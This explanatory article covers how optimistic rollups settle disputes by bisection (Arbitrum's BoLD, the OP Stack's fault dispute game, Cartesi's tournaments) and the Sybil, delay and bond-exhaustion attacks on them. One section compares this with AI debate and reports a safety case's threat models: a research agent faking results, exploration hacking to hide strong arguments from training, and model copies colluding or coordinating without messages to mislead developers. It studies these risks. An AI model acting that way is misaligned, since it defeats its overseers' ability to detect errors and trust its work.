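The penalty for a false claim on an optimistic rollup comes out of a bond that validators deposit in advance. This penalty discourages cheating but doesn't reward anyone for confirming a correct result. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *One Node, Two Roles* that Arbitrum and Base, the two largest optimistic rollups, let anyone become a validator, but validators typically earn nothing for their continuous work while every posted result is correct.

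Several proposals would pay nodes for executing the rollup's transactions, whether or not a dispute follows. In *Proof of Diligence* (2024), a participant feeds a fingerprint of its execution trace into a lottery that it can enter only with its own secret key, and gets paid if it wins. One operator can register under many names, run the program once and enter the lottery under all of them, so the rollup pays many names for a single check. *Proof of Diligence* requires each name to lock up a deposit, which makes this more expensive.

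Anchuri and colleagues call the number of operators who separately execute the program *execution diversity*, and calculate how much of it rewards can sustain. Let c be the cost of running a node and d the cost of claiming rewards under one more name. If the total reward never falls as names are added, and the rollup wants each operator to use one name, it can sustain at most 1 + 2d/c operators. The limit is low when names are cheap, because an existing operator then gains more by adding a name than a newcomer gains by running a node.

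A scheme called TRACE raises the cost of a name by requiring every name to produce its own proof about the whole trace, so a longer trace costs more per name. On Arbitrum One, this cost was measured at $0.91 per hour for a trace of about a million values, which supports two operators. A trace sixteen times as long supports 29. Alternatively, a reward that shrinks beyond a target number of names supports 30 without lengthening the trace. The operator counts come from a model of profit-maximising operators, so they show what the incentives allow, and real operators may behave differently. Most of the researchers behind this analysis work at Offchain Labs, which develops Arbitrum.

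Execution diversity is measured by the number of operators, regardless of the software they run. If thirty operators ran the same program with the same bug, they would all post the same false result, and the rollup would have no honest party.

### Where debate is supposed to get its honest party

In AI debate, nobody hires an honest debater. Irving and colleagues hope that zero-sum training will produce one.

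*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from a UK AI Security Institute team that includes Irving, sets out what would have to be true for this to work. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Here the system is an AI agent that does AI research inside a company, and the danger is that it sabotages the research, for instance by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps twelve hours and sends back a paper, and the company then resets the data centre.

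The argument makes four claims:

1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play.
2. When both play that well, their answers are right in all but a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate from rising.
4. The agent cannot do unacceptable harm with the few errors that remain.

The claim about best play corresponds to the assumption that one party in refereed delegation is honest. A server in refereed delegation only has to run its program to be honest, while a debater has to find the winning arguments during training. Training rewards only behaviour the system tries, so a system could avoid some strong arguments to keep training from reinforcing them, for example because it does not want people to learn of them. Buhl and colleagues call this *exploration hacking* and write that they do not know how to rule it out reliably. They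 suggest several tests, such as training one debater further while the other stays fixed. If the fixed debater's rewards hardly fall, it was probably not holding back.

The claim about correct answers depends on a judge without large systematic errors and a form of debate in which obfuscated arguments do not win. The version Buhl and colleagues have in mind also needs *stability*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities the debaters assign do not change the final answer. During training, a model that imitates human judgement decides the debates, so it must also imitate that judgement accurately. A blockchain contract does not need comparable assumptions because it executes the disputed instruction itself.

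Even if all four claims hold, they give a weaker guarantee than refereed delegation. A client with one honest server always gets the right answer unless the hash function is broken. The safety case allows a small share of wrong answers and assumes the worst, that the agent places them wherever the judge will miss them. The argument then depends on sabotage taking more bad actions than this error rate allows in one run. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind.

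### Two copies of one model

In the sketch, one system plays both sides of the debate during training. Both debaters have the same weights and training data, so they might make the same mistakes or cooperate against the judge. Two validators run by different people with different software have much less in common.

Collusion is less of a worry if the debaters care only about winning. Alice and Bob were tempted to collude in the minimal refereed mechanism because an invented report would earn them 220 in total. In a zero-sum game the two rewards always add up to the same amount, so colluding can't increase their total. If one copy keeps quiet about the other's lie, it loses whatever the other gains.

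That reply fails if the copies share a goal beyond winning debates. If that goal is to mislead the model's developers, both copies could leave a false claim unchallenged, each accepting a slightly lower score on some debates. Training should reduce this behaviour, because a copy that challenged the claim would score higher, but only if some copy tries challenging it. This is exploration hacking again, and the safety case has no established defence against it.

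Shared mistakes are the more serious part of the objection because they require no bad intent. If both copies believe a false theorem, neither will attack it, and nothing in training will reveal the mistake. Assigning the copies opposite sides, as a refereed game does, helps a little because one of them always argues for the true answer, whereas two servers can return the same false one. But a copy that has to argue against a theorem it wrongly believes still has to find the flaw, and it has no better chance of doing so than the copy defending the theorem. Using a model from another developer would remove the shared weights, but the two models would probably still have learned from much of the same text.

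Rollups can have the same problem when their validators all run the same program. Their operators have an easier remedy, because the specification determines the one correct next state, so another team can write a second program from it and compare the results. A question like whether a research paper is misleading has no such specification, so a second debater can't be written from one.

Buhl and colleagues' limit on harm assumes that the agent cannot coordinate its errors from one run to the next, and resetting the data centre is meant to stop it from passing messages to later runs. But copies of one system might coordinate without messages, because they would all reason in the same way and each could work out what the others would do. The sketch includes this among the ways its argument could fail, but offers no remedy.

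## How do blockchain rollups settle disputes by bisection?

Optimistic rollups rely on refereed delegation to protect users' funds. Suppose a user moves ten coins from Ethereum to a rollup, trades there for a month and then wants to withdraw the proceeds. A contract on Ethereum holds the coins that users have moved, and before it pays out, it must establish how many now belong to this user. That depends on every transaction the rollup has processed. If the contract re-executed them all, the rollup could never process more than Ethereum itself.

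The contract therefore receives a short claim about the rollup's state and waits for objections. Arbitrum's *BoLD*, a technical guide to the dispute protocol on the rollup Arbitrum One, describes the process. A program called the sequencer orders users' transactions, and another program publishes them on Ethereum in compressed batches. A validator executes the transactions and posts an *assertion*, a claim about the resulting state. If nobody challenges the assertion within 6.4 days, the contract confirms it, and users can make withdrawals based on it. If the sequencer leaves out a transaction that a user has submitted through Ethereum, anyone can force its inclusion after a delay.

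The window has to be long because an attacker might keep honest validators' transactions off Ethereum for a while. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced Arbitrum's current protocol, allows about a week for such censorship and only several hours for the moves of the dispute itself. The window's actual length of 6.4 days was unintended. Arbitrum counts the window in Ethereum blocks, and according to L2BEAT's *Stage 1 update*, a notice from a website that monitors and rates rollups, the setting assumed a block every 13 seconds, while Ethereum now produces one every 12.

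### One dispute on Arbitrum

Arbitrum's first dispute protocol went live in 2020 and handled disputes between two parties at a time. By Alvarez and colleagues' own account, it differed little from the one Canetti, Riva and Rothblum published in 2011, apart from a chess clock for each party and the allowance for censorship. BoLD (Bounded Liquidity Delay) replaced it in February 2025. It still uses bisection but lets any number of parties join a dispute.

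Suppose the validators agree about the rollup's state up to batch 5. Alice asserts that the last block of batch 10 has the hash 0x123. Bob executed the same transactions and correctly got 0x456, so he posts a rival assertion. Both have locked up bonds.

Each assertion also contains a *history commitment*, the root of a Merkle tree whose leaves are the hashes of all the rollup's blocks since batch 5. The tree has room for 2²⁶ blocks, about 67 million, and a validator with fewer blocks repeats the last block's hash until the tree is full.

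The history commitment makes BoLD stricter than the protocol in the sixteen-step example, where a cheater could make up answers during the search. Alice commits to all her block hashes before the search starts. When she must reveal her midpoint, she splits her tree into two halves, each with its own root, and proves that they come from the tree she posted, a check that only one split will pass. Anyone who has computed the same history can make the same move, so if Bob's computer fails, another honest validator can continue from where he stopped without knowing who he is.

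Arbitrum calls a claim about one stretch of history an *edge*. Two edges are rivals if they start from the same state and end in different ones, and a validator may bisect any edge that has a rival. For example, an edge over 33 hashes splits into two edges over 17 hashes each that share the middle hash. After at most 26 rounds, Alice and Bob agree on one block and disagree on the next.

The search then moves inside that block. The software that produces a block can run for up to 2⁴² instructions, about 4.4 trillion. Committing to the state after every instruction would take 4.4 trillion hashes, which comes to about 140 terabytes at 32 bytes each. (Arbitrum gives the figure as 4.35 terabytes, which would leave about one byte for each hash.) BoLD avoids this with two further levels:

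- At the *big-step* level, the parties commit to the machine's state once every 2²³ instructions. A block contains at most 2¹⁹ such stretches, so each commitment covers 524,288 hashes, or 17 megabytes.
- At the *small-step* level, they commit to the state after every instruction within the one disputed stretch. That makes about 8.4 million hashes, or 268 megabytes.

The levels spare the parties from hashing states that the dispute will never reach, though the search still takes up to 26 + 19 + 23 = 68 halvings. But Alice's assertion fixes only her block hashes, not the states inside a block, so each side needs a new commitment and a new bond when the search enters a lower level.

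The small-step level ends at a single disputed instruction. Bob sends the one-step proof to a contract on Ethereum, which executes the instruction and confirms his edge.

After the one-step proof, the contract still has to confirm Bob's assertion, which it does once the time credited to his top edge reaches a full challenge period. Each edge has a timer that runs as long as nobody has posted a rival to it, and an edge also inherits time from the edges below it. If Alice stalls instead of answering, Bob's total grows. Arbitrum's *Overview of BoLD* puts the longest possible dispute at just under 15 days, made up of two challenge periods plus two days in which a Security Council, a committee with emergency powers over the contracts, can step in.

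Arbitrum's *How BoLD bisection works* replays such a dispute from events on Arbitrum Sepolia, a public test network whose coins have no value. Validators created rival edges and bisected them at the block, big-step and small-step levels until the contract resolved the challenge. The replay is good evidence that the contracts and the validators' software can take a dispute through all three levels on a public network, but poor evidence of how well they would resist a determined attacker, since a test network holds nothing worth stealing.

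*BOLD, Permissionless Validation for Arbitrum Chains* (Felten and Jordan, 2023), which announced the protocol, includes the log of a test dispute run on a single computer. In the log, a validator named bob submits one-step proofs, the last step of the dispute, at the small-step level, and one of his edges wins.

### A tree of claims on the OP Stack

Optimism develops the OP Stack, a set of software for building rollups, and runs OP Mainnet on it. Optimism's *Fault Dispute Game*, the specification of its dispute procedure, arranges the same search as a tree. Somebody posts a *root claim* about the rollup's state, and every later claim counters an earlier one. A player has two possible moves:

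- To *attack* a claim is to disagree with it. The player states a value for an earlier point, halfway through the stretch that the claim covers.
- To *defend* is to agree with a claim and also with the claim that it counters. The error must then lie later, so the player states a value for a point further on.

In the sixteen-step machine example, the cheat claims state 16 is 14, while the honest party knows it is 74. The cheat's trace is the one with a single mistake, 91 instead of 90 at state 11. Positions in the table are numbered from the top of the tree, so the two branches below position n are 2n and 2n + 1.

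| Move | Position in the tree | State | Value claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheat posts the root claim | 1 | 16 | 14 |
| Honest party attacks | 2 | 8 | 44 |
| Cheat defends | 6 | 12 | 72 |
| Honest party attacks | 12 | 10 | 97 |
| Cheat defends | 26 | 11 | 91 |

The search visits states 8, 12, 10 and 11, as it did when a referee asked the questions. But each state needs one claim instead of two answers, because a player accepts the opponent's value by defending. When the cheat responds to 44 by defending, it concedes that state 8 is 44 and moves the argument to the second half of the run.

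Position 26 is at the bottom of this small tree, so no further claims are possible. The honest party asks the contract to execute the step from 97. The contract computes 90, so the cheat's claim of 91 falls. The result then passes up the tree by the rule that a claim falls if any claim against it stands. Since 91 has fallen, 97 stands, so 72 falls, 44 stands, and the root claim of 14 falls.

The real tree has 73 levels below the root. The first 30 search over successive states of the rollup. A claim at level 31 commits to the whole execution trace between two neighbouring states, and the remaining 42 levels search that trace. The trace can contain up to 2⁴² instructions, the same limit as on Arbitrum. A contract on Ethereum executes the instruction at the bottom, which is written for the MIPS processor design.

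Each side has a clock of 3.5 days, which runs while the other side waits for a move. A player who answers late may inherit a clock with little time left from a malicious teammate, so the contract extends it, usually to three hours. According to L2BEAT's *OP Mainnet*, these extensions can total 10 days and 3 hours on a path through the whole tree.

Players on the OP Stack do not commit to a history in advance. As L2BEAT points out, a player can therefore post a true claim at the top and a false midpoint further down, so an honest player has to watch for false claims that appear to support the correct result.

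### A machine that runs Linux

Cartesi, a project that builds rollups for ordinary software, uses a larger machine. The Cartesi Machine emulates RISC-V, a modern open processor design, closely enough to run Linux, so developers can use existing databases and programming languages. Cartesi's researchers developed the tournaments in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*, and the electricity-billing test in that paper ran on an early version of their system.

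A processor that can run Linux has many instructions, and a contract that could referee all of them would be long and hard to check. Cartesi therefore uses two processors. Programs run on a large one with the full set of instructions. The other is much smaller and handles only whole-number arithmetic and a few other basic operations. A compiler translates the emulator of the large processor into instructions for the small one, so each instruction on the large processor becomes a sequence of instructions on the small one. The contract on Ethereum only has to be able to execute the small processor's instructions.

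Cartesi has two algorithms for disputes among many parties. In both, the length of a dispute grows with the logarithm of the number of opponents, but it grows much more slowly in the newer one. *The Dave Fraud-Proof Algorithm* estimates that a dispute would take two to five challenge periods for any realistic number of fake identities.

| | Arbitrum One | OP Mainnet | Cartesi |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | One WebAssembly instruction | One MIPS instruction | One instruction of the small RISC-V processor |
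| Rounds | Up to 68 halvings, in three levels | Up to 73 moves | 34 halvings for ten billion large instructions, then more within the disputed one |
| Longest dispute | Two periods of 6.4 days, plus two days | Two clocks of 3.5 days, plus up to 10 days and 3 hours of extensions | Two to five challenge periods with the newer algorithm |
| Who may take part | Anyone who can post the bond | Anyone who can post the bond | Anyone, on its Honeypot rollup |

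### Making the steps checkable

Bisection requires honest parties' traces to match bit for bit, and most ordinary software would not produce matching traces. Alvarez and colleagues write the rule that turns one state into the next as a function, F. On a rollup, F represents a particular machine and a particular sequence of transactions already stored on Ethereum. All the engineering is meant to make real software behave like F.

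The machine needs a fixed set of instructions. Arbitrum's developers write the rollup's software in Go. Validators' computers run it directly for speed, but disputes use a version compiled from the same source code to WebAssembly (WASM), a compact instruction set that many kinds of computer can run. On the OP Stack, developers compile a program called kona-client to MIPS instructions, and the contract stores the hash of the machine's starting state with that program loaded. A party that runs a modified program starts from a state with a different hash and loses at the first step.

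Nothing outside the machine may influence its execution. An ordinary program can read the clock or draw a random number. If Alice's and Bob's machines read different clocks, both could be honest and still produce different traces. The search would then lead the contract to the instruction that read the clock, and the contract would reject at least one honest party. Cannon, the MIPS emulator for OP Stack disputes, offers the program only a limited set of operating-system calls. The security firm Hacken notes that Cannon's designers tailored these calls for deterministic operation. Since 2025 Cannon has also run programs with several threads. Threads normally take turns in an unpredictable order, but in a fault proof the machine's state must determine that order too.

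Everyone must also have the same inputs. An honest validator who had not seen one transaction would compute a different state, so a rollup publishes all its transactions on the main chain. The program in the emulator has no internet connection to fetch them, so the OP Stack uses a *preimage oracle*, a store in which the address of each piece of data is its own hash. The program starts with the hash of a recent Ethereum block and a few other values. It looks up the data behind that hash, finds further hashes inside, and follows them to every published transaction. On a challenger's computer, a helper program supplies the data. False data would have the wrong hash, so the helper can't substitute it.

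If the disputed instruction reads from this store, a player must first upload the data to a contract on Ethereum, which hashes it and checks the address. If the data is too large for one transaction, a player uploads it in chunks of 136 bytes and states the hash function's intermediate result after each one. Anyone who finds a wrong intermediate result can make the contract recompute the hash step for that chunk. This second, smaller fraud proof inside the first needs no bisection, because all the chunks and intermediate results are public and a challenger can point straight to the wrong one.

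Finally, the contract needs its own version of the machine. Optimism maintains two versions of Cannon. One is a Go program that generates the proof of an instruction, and the other is a contract, *MIPS64.sol*, that verifies it. The designs don't restrict which machine this can be. *The game's afoot*, by OP Labs, the company that builds the OP Stack, describes the machine as any function that takes an agreed state and some inputs and returns the next state.

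The two versions must agree on every instruction. If they differed on one, every honest party would compute a trace containing a step the contract rejects, and a cheat who knew about the difference could win. Arbitrum says the soundness of its protocol depends on the contract and the compiled software giving equivalent results. The sixteen-step example assumed that the referee's arithmetic was correct, but on a rollup somebody has to write that arithmetic and could make a mistake, which is a good reason for Cartesi to keep its contract small.

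### Who can dispute a result in 2026

Anyone can now dispute a result on the two rollups in the table that have the most users. Optimism opened disputes on OP Mainnet to the public on 10 June 2024. Bankless, a cryptocurrency news outlet, reported in February 2025 that Arbitrum had done the same on Arbitrum One by launching BoLD. Before BoLD, only a little more than ten approved, well-known organisations could validate Arbitrum's results. OP Mainnet changed its claims on 24 September 2026 to refer to moments in time instead of block numbers, but it kept the bisection game open to everyone.

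Arbitrum recommends that other chains built on its technology adopt BoLD but keep an approved list of validators, which would limit who can dispute a result. It has worked out suitable settings only for Arbitrum One and does not endorse open validation elsewhere.

Cartesi's tournaments have run on Ethereum's main network since June 2025 in Honeypot, a rollup built to be attacked. Anyone who breaks it can keep the money inside, initially $1,000 in Cartesi's own token. A later version fixed a fail-stop bug, and Cartesi (2026) was still reporting work on the fraud-proof system in its July update. Unlike a test network, Honeypot offers attackers real money, but $1,000 is a weak incentive compared with the sums held on a large rollup.

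Neither Arbitrum nor Optimism, in explaining its system, describes a dispute on a main network that reached a one-step proof. Their examples come from test networks. Arbitrum replays events from Sepolia, and Optimism uses a game on OP Sepolia to show how bonds rise. Deterrence may be the reason, since a cheat who expects to lose a large bond has no reason to start. But the one-step proof, on which the rest of the system depends, has apparently never had to stop a real theft.

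A contract referees the bisection game, but the rollups' designers have also let people overrule it. On OP Mainnet, a Guardian can reject the result during a further delay after the game ends, and the Security Council and the Optimism Foundation can together replace the contracts immediately and without notice. L2BEAT rates OP Mainnet at Stage 1 and gave Arbitrum One the same rating at the end of 2025. A rollup at Stage 2, the next stage, has given up such safeguards in ordinary use.

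### The move to validity proofs

A validity rollup's contract accepts a result only with a cryptographic proof that it is correct, so no honest party has to watch for false results and users don't have to wait a week to withdraw their money. The industry calls these proofs *zero-knowledge* or ZK proofs, although rollups use them because they are short, not to keep anything secret.

Base, the rollup run by the exchange Coinbase, adopted the OP Stack's fault proofs in October 2024 and replaced them on 28 May 2026, according to Bankless' *Base Deploys Its Azul Upgrade on Mainnet* (2026). Base says it replaced them because every withdrawal took at least seven days, and because someone had to challenge every bad proposal, so an attacker with enough money might post more false claims than honest challengers could afford to fight.

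Base still accepts results by default if no one disputes them in time, so it has not become a pure validity rollup. Normally, a computer re-executes the transactions, and a protected area inside it, called a trusted execution environment, signs the result with a key that never leaves that area. A result with only this signature has a five-day dispute window. If a ZK proof of the same result also arrives, the window shrinks to one day. Anyone can still run a challenger, but a challenger who finds a false result now submits a ZK proof against it in one message instead of playing a bisection game.

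In February, Optimism (2026) announced that validity proofs would become the standard method on the OP Stack, starting with OP Mainnet, and would remove the challenge period. After the September upgrade, OP Mainnet was still settling disputes by bisection. Celo, a smaller chain, has already switched to ZK-based verification, according to *Jello Hardfork Successfully Activates on Mainnet, Introducing OP Succinct Lite*.

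Arbitrum intends to keep bisection as a fallback to ZK proofs. In the design it described in August 2026, the contract would confirm an assertion as soon as it had a valid ZK proof and a new committee had attested to the same result. If no proof arrived, the assertion would go through the usual challenge window, with BoLD available to settle a dispute. The new prover runs the same rollup software as the dispute protocol, inside a virtual machine that produces a proof of its own execution.

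Validity proofs still need most of the engineering built for fraud proofs. They too require a deterministic machine, and the contract must be able to check that the machine processed the right transactions. Arbitrum's developers can already prove that a real block was executed correctly, but they still have to prove that its inputs were the messages waiting on Ethereum. They also want to cut the cost of proving. Holders of Arbitrum's governance token would then have to approve the use of validity proofs on Arbitrum One, and as of August Offchain Labs had not yet submitted the proposal to them.

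## What can still go wrong with fraud proofs?

Base gave up bisection partly because a rich attacker might post more false claims than honest challengers could afford to fight. Bisection would still lead the contract to a false step in every dispute the honest side fought. But the honest side must join each dispute, answer in time, pay for its moves and have the program's input, and the contract must have no serious bugs. An attacker can target any of these requirements even if it can't hide an error.

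### One attacker with many names

Anyone can open a new blockchain account for free, so one person can pose as thousands of validators on a rollup. Computer scientists call this a *Sybil attack*.

Canetti and colleagues suggested two ways to handle more than two parties. The referee can hold a series of disputes and eliminate at least one dishonest party in each, or every party can dispute with everyone it disagrees with at the same time. Both are manageable with four dishonest servers. With a thousand false identities and a week per dispute, the series could last nineteen years, while the simultaneous version would put the honest party in a thousand disputes at once. In *Dave*, Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira (2024) describe limiting the number of players as the alternative, but then most people can no longer defend the rollup.

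### Losing on purpose

A knockout tournament works if every party reports a different result. Half the parties go out in each round, so the honest party could outlast a thousand opponents in ten rounds, with one dispute per round. The tournament fails once a dishonest party also reports the correct result.

The sixteen-step machine's true result is 74, which Bob honestly reports. Mallory enters twice, as Max, who also reports 74, and as Mia, who reports 14. The referee happens to pair Max with Mia and asks both for state 8. Mia gives the true value, 44, and Max says 50. The search moves to the first half of the run, where they agree on 20, 83 and 48 for states 4, 6 and 7. The referee calculates 3 × 48 + 1 = 145, subtracts 101 and gets 44. Max's value for state 8 was false, so he loses, and Mia advances to the next round with a false result.

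After Max's defeat, the referee has to decide whether to reject 74 or only Max. If it rejects 74, Bob loses without having played. If it rejects only Max, every honest party must defend 74 itself, because none of them can trust anyone else who reports it.

Bob and Max might also meet each other in the tournament. They report the same result, so the referee has no disagreement to search and cannot eliminate either of them. It could merge them into a team, but the team must then give one answer for state 8, and Bob says 44 while Max says 50. The referee must settle this dispute before it can continue, and a larger group of colluders can start another at the next midpoint. According to *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*, the honest party may in the worst case have to supply a one-step proof for every step of the computation. In that case, the referee would save no work by delegating the computation.

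In *Fraud Proofs Are Broken*, a Cartesi contributor wrote that the original two-party protocol "doesn't reveal lies, it reveals liars." Max's defeat shows the referee that Max lied about state 8, but not whether 74 is correct.

Arbitrum's first dispute protocol avoided the wrong verdict by having each party represent only itself, but an attacker could still cause a long delay because a party could be in only one dispute at a time. Arbitrum's researchers describe an attack in which one of the attacker's accounts backs a false result and all the others back the correct one. If the attacker can influence the order of transactions, it can make that first account face its accomplices before any honest party. Each accomplice uses as much time as it can and then loses deliberately. With N accounts, this delays the result by about 2N challenge periods, so ten accounts could hold up withdrawals for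 around twenty weeks. Because of this attack, Arbitrum kept its list of approved validators until BoLD.

### Committing to the whole trace

Diego Nehab and Augusto Teixeira proposed a remedy in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*. Before the tournament starts, each party posts a *computation hash*, the root of a Merkle tree whose leaves are the state hashes at every step of the run. Each party also proves that the first state in its tree is the agreed starting state. The referee puts parties with the same root into one team, and the teams play each other.

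BoLD's history commitment uses the same idea. Arbitrum's researchers say they developed it independently. Cartesi published its version in December 2022, and a preliminary description of BoLD followed in August 2023.

In a match, the referee works its way down both teams' trees:

1. It asks each team for the two hashes directly below its root and checks that they produce that root.
2. If the teams' left-hand hashes differ, their first disagreement lies in the first half of the run, so the referee continues with the left branches. If the left-hand hashes match, it continues with the right branches.
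3. It repeats this until it reaches the first state on which the teams disagree.
4. It asks for a one-step proof of that state and eliminates the team that cannot supply a valid one.

Only one pair of hashes fits each root unless somebody can find a hash collision, so a team member cannot give a false answer during the search. The referee can therefore accept an answer from any member, honest or not. Comparing whole branches also always finds the first disagreement, which ordinary bisection can miss.

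If Max posts the same root as Bob, he can no longer claim that state 8 is 50, because his hashes would not match the root. To claim 50, he has to put it in his tree, which gives him a different root and puts him on a different team from Bob. The referee can then reject his trace without affecting Bob's, even though both end in 74. Max could still join Bob's team and refuse to answer, but Bob can answer for the team.

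For p parties, the honest party's effort on the main chain falls from O(p(k log t + k log s)) to O((log p)(k log t + k log s)). The factor k log t + k log s is the effort for one dispute, so the number of disputes now grows with log p instead of p. The honest party plays nine matches if it has 300 opponents and twenty if it has a million. If the losers' deposits go to the winner, the honest party's reward grows in proportion to the number of attackers, while its effort grows only logarithmically.

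This requires the honest party to compute a state hash after every instruction, which takes far longer than running the program. Nehab and Teixeira avoid most of this extra work by playing the tournament in stages, which work like BoLD's levels. The parties first commit to widely spaced states and then, in finer detail, to the stretch on which two teams disagree.

The stages give Max back some of his freedom. He can join Bob's team by posting the same coarse commitment, then post a different fine one. The team splits, and the match turns into a smaller tournament that Bob also has to win. Max still cannot get Bob's claim rejected, but he can delay Bob and make him post an extra bond.

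### Three hundred cheats against one honest party

The smaller test of these rules was the 248-step program on which one honest party beat 279 cheating machines. For the larger test, Nehab and Teixeira used the electricity-billing program, with its 10,248,000,888 instructions, and built three cheating machines for each of the 100 households. The first was the cheat that altered readings just after the signature check. The second altered them before the check, so that the check failed, and the third changed the household's bill after the program had stored it. Building the cheats took considerably longer than writing the billing program, which took less than a day.

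All 301 parties and the referee ran on one 48-core computer. The tournament had four stages, in which the parties recorded the state every 2²⁴ instructions, then every 2¹⁴, then every 2⁷, and finally after every instruction. The honest party won in 128 minutes. A match took about 8 minutes and the tournament had nine rounds, so Nehab and Teixeira estimate that it would have taken 72 minutes if each party had its own processor core.

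The reported overhead of hashing in the first stage is 150%, but the timings, 109 seconds without hashing and 250 seconds with it, give an overhead of about 130%. With eight cores, the time with hashing falls to 163 seconds, which matches the reported 50% overhead.

The experiment is good evidence that the rules hold up against hundreds of cheats using various tricks. It doesn't show how long a tournament would take on Ethereum. The referee was an ordinary server on the same computer, so the parties paid no transaction fees, and nobody blocked their messages or stalled to gain time.

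### Delay and censorship

If a party misses a deadline on a blockchain, the contract cannot distinguish stalling from censorship by an attacker. Rollup designers allow for a week of censorship on Ethereum. This week is the attacker's *censorship budget*, which it can use all at once or in pieces. A deadline shorter than a week could eliminate an honest party whose moves are censored, but allowing a week for each of several dozen moves could make a dispute last most of a year. A chess clock solves this within one match by giving each side a week plus a few hours for all its moves together.

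In a tournament, however, the clocks restart every round. Arbitrum's researchers calculated how long eight false claims could delay the result if the attacker let its clocks run down and censored nobody. A single-stage tournament would take four rounds, or four weeks, while BoLD would take one week. Each added stage multiplies the delay, so with two stages the same eight claims could hold up the result for 4² = 16 weeks. With three stages, four false claims could hold it up for 3³ = 27 weeks and cost the attacker fewer than 80 bonds.

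These figures come from a competitor, which had to invent some of the rules because the 2022 paper did not model censorship. But Cartesi's own researchers, Nehab and colleagues, later also criticised the 2022 tournament for large delays, and they estimate 22 weeks for a very large attack on the single-stage version.

Delays can be worse on a chain that settles its disputes on another rollup instead of on Ethereum. If that rollup's sequencer ignores someone's transactions, they may have to wait 24 hours before forcing each one through. Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ* gives the example of a dispute with 50 moves, which could take 50 days. Arbitrum's software now includes a feature that shortens the wait if the sequencer keeps causing delays. After roughly two days of delays, the wait drops from 24 hours to a minimum, then gradually returns to 24 hours over weeks of normal service.

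### Running the honest side out of money

BoLD limits delay by making the honest side fight every false claim at the same time. An attacker who cannot win a dispute might still succeed if the defenders run out of money, computing power or room for their transactions. *Fraud Proofs Are Broken* describes all three attacks. The attacker can invent state hashes without running a program, while the defenders have to compute the true ones. It can also bundle many moves into one transaction, and the resulting congestion raises everyone's fees. A successful attacker could take everything the rollup holds, while successful defenders would win none of it.

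Bonds are meant to make such an attack too expensive. On Arbitrum One, anyone who posts an assertion locks up 3,600 ETH (Ethereum's currency), and the two lower levels of a dispute require bonds of 555 and 79 ETH. Honest parties need only one 3,600 ETH bond between them because they all back the same claim. But every false assertion starts a separate dispute, and the defenders must post the lower-level bonds in each one.

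Arbitrum says it chose the bonds so that an attacker spends ten times as much as the defenders, which means defending against a $1 billion attack would cost about $100 million. Nehab and colleagues put the ratio at 6.5 in one place and imply about 7.5 in another. The listed bonds support the lower figure, since 3,600 is about 6.5 times 555. The FAQ also gives the challenge bonds for a full dispute as 1,110 ETH, which the amounts for each level do not explain. At any of these ratios, the defenders' costs grow in proportion to the attacker's spending.

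Raising the bonds increases the attacker's disadvantage, but fewer people can afford to take part. Suppose one dispute costs $1,000 in computing and fees, and the designers of a three-level system want a tenfold advantage at each level. The lowest bond must then be $10,000, the next $100,000 and the top one $1 million. A hundredfold advantage at each level would require a top bond of $1 billion.

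Arbitrum has a contract that lets strangers pool their money to post the bond behind an assertion. They do not have to trust each other, because each can run the program and check the assertion before contributing. After a false assertion appears, they have about 6.4 days to raise the bond.

Arbitrum pays those who post challenge bonds only 1% of what it confiscates. A larger reward might attract more contributors, but an attacker could then post the honest side's bonds itself, recover much of what it lost on the false claim, and delay withdrawals at little cost.

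The OP Stack requires a bond with every move, starting small and rising as the dispute goes deeper. Nehab and colleagues, who work on a competing protocol, estimate that defenders need at least 51% of what the attacker is willing to lose, so an attacker with about twice their money could beat them. In 2024, Arbitrum's researchers knew of no analysis that established the security of Optimism's protocol.

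### BoLD against Dave

Dave, the successor to Cartesi's 2022 tournament, limits what the honest party has to spend. Nehab and colleagues recommend 18-hour rounds and groups of four claims. Each claim plays the other three in its group at the same time. A claim that does not win all its matches is demoted, and after 21 demotions it is eliminated.

Demotions let the contract penalise silence without eliminating an honest party. An attacker has to use at least 8 hours of its censorship budget to make the honest claim lose a round, so 21 lost rounds would take a whole week of censorship. The budget therefore covers the whole dispute instead of resetting each round. Dave also groups claims with similar numbers of demotions. Otherwise an attacker could repeatedly sacrifice half its accounts to keep the other half free of demotions.

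Dave needs no stages because each of its steps is a long stretch of the program, so the parties can commit to the state after every step without much extra hashing. The contract checks a validity proof of the disputed step instead of re-running it.

Nehab and colleagues compare the protocols in an attack that costs 3 million ETH, which would pay for a million false claims on Dave:

| Protocol | Honest side's bond (ETH) | Its expenses (ETH) | Delay |
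|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 3 | 7 | 5 weeks |
| 2022 tournament, one stage | 1 | 1 | 22 weeks |
| BoLD, one level | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 week |
| BoLD, three levels, as on Arbitrum One | 3,600 | 461,539 | 1 week |

The five-week figure applies only if the attacker censors nobody. If the attacker also uses its full censorship budget, the same attack takes about 50 days with the recommended settings, longer than the two to five weeks that Nehab and colleagues promise. They propose a change that would reduce this to 28 days, but have not proved that it works as well as they expect.

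In reply, Victor Shoup, one of BoLD's designers, argues in *Fraud Proof Protocols* that Dave should be compared with single-level BoLD, because both would use validity proofs for the last step, and three-level BoLD does not. He then works out how much the defenders need.

Let T be the attacker's budget, B the bond, and P the defenders' cost of answering one false claim. The attacker can pay for T/B false claims, so the defenders need at most (T/B) × P + B. Raising the bond reduces the first term but increases the second, and the total is smallest, at 2√(TP), when B = √(TP). For an attack of 3 million ETH and a cost of 1.3 ETH per false claim, the bond is about 2,000 ETH and the total about 4,000 ETH, which agrees with the total in the Cartesi table. The defenders' costs grow with the square root of the attacker's budget, while on Dave they grow with its logarithm.

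Shoup concedes that Dave costs the defenders less, but objects that an attacker can delay it cheaply. One false claim, with a bond of 3 ETH, forces 21 rounds. Even with the faster 10-hour rounds that Nehab and colleagues propose, these take 8.75 days, which is 1.75 days more than the usual week. Eight false claims extend the delay to 12 days. Single-level BoLD takes only a few hours longer than a week unless the attacker actually censors somebody.

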